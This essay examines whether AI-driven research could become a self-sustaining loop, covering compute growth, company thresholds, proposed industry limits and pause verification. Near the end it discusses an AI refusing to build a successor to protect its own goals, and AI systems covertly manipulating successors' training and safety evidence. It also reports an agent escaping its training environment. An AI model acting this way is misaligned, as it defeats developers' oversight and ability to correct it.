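AI has helped design chips for several years, but its documented contributions are small parts of the job. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to decide where to place large blocks of circuitry. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that in less than six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those human experts needed months to make. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips. Other researchers tested a version of the method and found that older software did as well or better. Google replied that these researchers had skipped the advance training its own engineers gave the system.

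In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. The change went into the design of an upcoming chip, although standard design software had independently found the same simplification. AlphaEvolve's better-known gain came from improving how Google assigns jobs to machines, a software change that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. At the rate the world was adding AI chips in 2026, capacity grows by 0.7% in less than three days.

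Chip companies publish little about how they use AI, and newer models are much more capable, so AI probably does more now than these cases show. In these cases, AI speeds up some design steps and people do the rest, which is far from a loop that runs on its own.

### Delays in the physical world

A new chip design can go into production within weeks if the factory already has the right equipment, but making the chips in large numbers takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that factories would need about a year to make as many AI chips as already existed. A company could get enough for one large training run sooner by giving that run a bigger share of its chips.

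Improvements to the manufacturing process take longer because ASML has to build new machines and chipmakers have to install them. New factories take years. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. Even if robots built factories faster, chipmakers would still have to wait for the specialised machines inside, which are made in other factories.

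Getting electricity can take just as long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) blames slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment for holding back data centres. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

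Long delays can make a strong loop slower than a weak one. Suppose each improvement in chip production leads to one twice as large, but only after five years. By Burtsev's formula, the effect can grow by at most about 15% a year. If each improvement in software leads to one only 1.33 times as large, but does so after six months, the formula allows growth of about 77% a year.

AI might shorten the delays. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to work first on whatever brings benefits soonest, and then on ways to build factories faster. They point out that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days, so something that computes can physically be produced very fast. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that chips flexible enough to do so might take longer to make.

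### How fast computing power is growing

Computing power was already growing fast in 2026, mostly through human work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip from 2022. Together, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much power as New York City uses.

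Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. There were signs of a further slowdown after 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may only have reflected a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

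The largest single sites grew even faster. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the leading sites rose by about 40% a year.

Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) puts the electricity use of all data centres at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA's November projection was that this would double to 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That share equals roughly 44 gigawatts of continuous power, on top of the 10 or so that AI chips needed in early 2026. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, this is enough for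 AI computing capacity to double roughly every year until 2030, which is slower than it grew in 2026.

### The economic loop

An AI company can get more chips without designing or building them. A better model can attract more customers and investors, whose money the company can spend on chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can run through one company's revenue or through the output of the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents the economy-wide version. Investment adds computing power, which lets AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

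The loop is already running at the level of individual companies. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, and that its compute spending is quadrupling each year. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September that AI companies mostly paid for their spending with investors' money. Anthropic's revenue came close to covering its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, but its plans still depend on far larger sums.

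*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models when such loops lead to an explosion. In the model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, but the result suggests that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal once AI does all the software research. Bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion in the model as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

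Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition with three terms. With p, q and β as in their basic model, it is

pq/β + y(t + d) + qy(e + k)/β > 1

Here y is the percentage rise in output, or in a company's budget, when AI becomes 1% more capable. Capability rises by t with 1% more training compute and by d with 1% more data. Discovery speeds up by e with 1% more experimental compute and by k with 1% more inference compute. The formula assumes that investment in compute and data grows in proportion to output.

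Suppose that β is 0.6, p is 0.4, q and t are both 1, d is 0, and e and k add up to 0.6. If a 1% gain in capability raises the budget by 0.2%, the terms are

| Term | What better AI does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pq/β | Improves algorithms directly | 0.67 |
| y(t + d) | Pays for training compute and data | 0.20 |
| qy(e + k)/β | Pays for compute used in research | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.07 |

Each loop would fade if it ran alone, but together they pass the threshold. In this example, y has to be above about 0.17.

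Recent trends allow a crude estimate of y. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year. If better models caused all the revenue growth, y would be ln 3 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.48, and the total would be 1.6.

The economy-wide figure is far lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If effective compute grew 1,000-fold in that time, y would be about 0.001, and the economic terms would add almost nothing.

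The company figure is too high, since some customers would have arrived without better models, but that doesn't fully explain such a large difference between the two figures. AI companies have so far grown mainly by attracting money that customers and investors would otherwise have spent elsewhere. This can accelerate AI as long as there is more such money to attract. After that, the loop must include the growth of the economy itself.

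### Why growth in computing power may slow

Anthropic's compute spending was running at close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would exceed the world's annual output, around $120 trillion, within six years. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as running out of GDP. Productivity may not rise fast enough to support the investment that AI research needs. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, further growth in computing power has to come from better or cheaper chips.

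AI could postpone this limit by making the economy grow faster, but it would have to do so soon. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double, while spending that quadruples every year doubles every six months. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was already on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or use their reserves.

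Investors' caution could slow growth in computing power before the money runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, he met with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Computing power can grow tenfold a year if each step takes one year, but only about 2.2-fold a year if larger data centres and power plants stretch each step to three years. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expected growth to fall below the recent rate of fivefold a year within about two years, and thought it probably already had.

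Local opposition adds to these limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, or about two years of Anthropic's compute spending at its late-2026 rate, so opposition had slowed the expansion but had not come close to stopping it.

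The case for a slowdown is strong, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever. The timing is much less certain. Computing power could grow many times over before spending reaches that limit, and AI able to do all AI research might arrive in the meantime. If it arrives after growth has slowed, it will have fewer new chips, and further progress will depend more on the software loop.

### What waiting for other industries would mean

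AI research would depend on the chip and power industries for supplies rather than for discoveries, which it might need from neuroscience. Researchers already know how to use more chips, so they would be waiting for deliveries.

The loop could be slower. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a gradual scenario in which software and chip technology cannot sustain acceleration by themselves, but all three loops together can. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 because factories take so long to build, and it speeds up over time. They also describe a bumpy path, on which software rapidly improves about 1,000-fold and then slows until better chips and more factories restart the acceleration. Either way, AI far beyond human level might not arrive until after a long industrial expansion.

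The loop could also break if software research gets harder faster than AI improves, spending reaches its limit, and robots can't replace the people who build factories and power lines. AI would still improve, but roughly at the pace at which human industry supplied better chips, and AI's work in the laboratory would not make that pace keep rising.

The loop could also include the industries it depends on. If AI did the chip research and robots built the factories, chips would no longer be an outside input, and AI could work on the remaining delays. This would require AI that is good at physical work and at jobs where few results are easy to check, the areas where progress has been slowest. A software explosion could take place inside one American company, but better chips also depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the government of any of these countries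 could restrict what its companies supply.

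## Decisions that could slow or stop the loop

Some limits on the loop are choices. A government can block chip exports, and a company can delay a model or agree with its rivals on limits. An AI system might one day refuse to build its successor.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It includes a threshold for automated AI R&D, which Anthropic would cross if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" would also count, if it met three conditions:

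- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is a demanding test. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Making two years of progress in one would mean an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of software progress.

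In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". The new definition excludes steady progress, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The threshold still differs from the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because a company can cross it while its stock of chips keeps growing.

Anthropic wrote in a securities filing at the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's finding of roughly doubled progress meant the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders can't easily check that expectation, since Anthropic removed details of its forecasts from METR's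 published assessment. But if only observed progress counted, the warning would come after the acceleration had begun.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Semafor reports that under its earlier policy, the company would have stopped training at a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, and have outside experts review its risk reports.

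Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it lost the lead. The second is when every competitor at this level has strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

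Anthropic also has a financial reason to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop, and will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### A limit based on text prediction

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on industry-wide limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

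They suggested perplexity as a shared measure. It is another form of the loss figures that Pachocki had published a week earlier. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better text prediction, and that perplexity can track this no matter how much of the research is done by AI. He wanted developers not to cross a first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

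*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. Constantin also notes that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

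There may be little time to settle these details. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once loss falls to about 0.70. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from later reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores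 142.5, a gap as large as a year of Anthropic's progress before the recent acceleration. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

The companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 110 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.91, about the same as GPT-4's. If the other uses 143 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.70, and the model seems to have reached the level that worries OpenAI.

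Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem. The companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and an independent party to keep it secret. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay proposes.

Even a well-measured limit on loss would restrict only how well a model could predict text, not how cheaply a company could run it. Cheaper models just within the limit could still produce Ord's "labour explosion", in which only the quantity of AI labour grows. AI research could therefore keep accelerating under the limit, and a company might move far past the old limit soon after the industry raised it.

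### What a pause would require

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic set out conditions for a broader pause. Several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would join such a pause.

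An agreement to slow or stop AI development would be especially hard to verify. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its chips have many other uses. Every participant would also be tempted to cheat, because a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as evidence that countries can verify agreements about complex technology. But it adds that such verification systems took decades to build, and it doesn't think AI developers have that long.

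Some critics doubt that anyone will try to slow the loop. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa questioned whether Anthropic really wanted to slow down and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a leading company will sometimes stop work even when stopping hurts it, but it is much weaker evidence that rivals would stop together, or for long.

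One company could pause immediately without anyone's agreement, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change who leads. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year. If the rival keeps its pace, it catches up after four months and is eight months ahead when the pause ends. The pause delays the most advanced AI by only four months, and the new leader may be less careful.

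This calculation assumes that the rival doesn't depend on the leader's discoveries. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, two laboratories crossed the threshold only by learning from each other. If one stopped, the other's reproduction number would fall from 1.1 to 0.7, and its improvements would start to fade. A pause by one company could therefore matter a great deal if companies learn a lot from one another and none can sustain the loop alone, but it would have much less effect on a rival that already can.

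### Which input to limit

An agreement could limit the number of chips, the computing power companies use for experiments, or the share of the research that AI does.

Chips are the easiest input to count, because few factories make the most advanced ones and large data centres use conspicuous amounts of electricity. Local opposition to data centres already slows their growth a little. But the software feedback loop doesn't need new chips. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a company with no new chips had about a 60% chance of making three years of progress in one year. Freezing the number of chips would slow the loop more if the best algorithms work well only in ever larger training runs.

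Limiting experimental compute would affect research more directly. The table shows the share of research effort that would remain after a 90% cut in experimental compute, calculated using Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights for labour and compute.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Same labour | Ten times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 32% | 100% | No limit |
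| 2 | 43% | 302% | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, the cut keeps research slow however many AI researchers the company adds. If σ is 1 or more, enough AI labour can make up for the lost experiments. Nobody can say how long such a limit would hold, because the available data aren't enough to determine σ. Inspectors would also have to know how the chips were being used, since the same chips can run experiments or serve customers. Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute in September, but an agreement between rivals would need figures that outsiders had checked.

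A limit on AI labour could reserve some research tasks for people. By Amdahl's law, reserving a tenth of the work would limit the speed-up to tenfold. If tasks are complements, the reserved share would also stop the loop from accelerating indefinitely, because lasting acceleration in Tadepalli's model requires the human share to keep shrinking. In theory, this is the most reliable of the three limits, since it would work even if labour could easily replace compute. It may also be the hardest to enforce, because an engineer could approve an AI system's plans without reading them and still appear to be doing the reserved work.

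### Whether AI would want to build its successor

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems might themselves refuse to continue the loop. People have reason to fear AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to ensure that it will share their goals. An AI system that can't ensure its successor will share its goals faces the same danger. Suppose a system wants to protect a forest, and its developer asks it to design a more capable system. If the successor has a different goal, it could take over the first system's resources and let the forest burn. The first system would then serve its own goal better by not building the successor. The same reasoning applies to a system changing itself, if the change might alter its goals.

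The argument requires an AI system that has goals beyond its current task, understands the danger and can't solve the alignment problem. If it could solve the problem, it would have no reason to hold back. So the reluctance would matter most if AI became very good at AI R&D before it became good at alignment. The loop would then lose AI labour when that labour was most valuable. Anthropic mentions a similar possibility, that future models might be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't make it safe.

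Competition weakens the argument, just as it weakens the case for a lone pause. Suppose an AI system thinks a successor it builds has a 40% chance of sharing its goals, while one from a rival company has a 5% chance. If the rival would otherwise build its successor first and dominate, the system does better by building its own. It could try to agree with the rival's system that neither would build a successor, but each would have to verify that the other was complying.

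Developers could also train the reluctance away, since they reward models for finishing assigned research and would probably correct or replace a model that refused. A model that cares only about completing its current task has no reason to mind what its successor wants. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, so any reluctance it had didn't stop it from doing the work. That doesn't refute Salib's argument, because Claude may lack the long-term goals or foresight the argument requires.

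Some improvements don't put an AI system's goals at risk. If a system writes code that runs it twice as fast, its goals don't change and the same chips can do twice as much research. A reluctant system could accept many such improvements, along with better tools and more copies of itself. If cheaper AI labour is enough to sustain acceleration, the loop could speed up research considerably before anyone had to train a successor whose goals might differ.

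A system that cared about its goals might also find it better to help build its successor, and secretly try to pass those goals on, than to refuse. Anthropic's policy covers this danger, because AI systems working inside an AI company may be able to manipulate how their successors learn and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The concern for its own goals that Salib expects to hold an AI system back would then give it a reason to keep the loop going.
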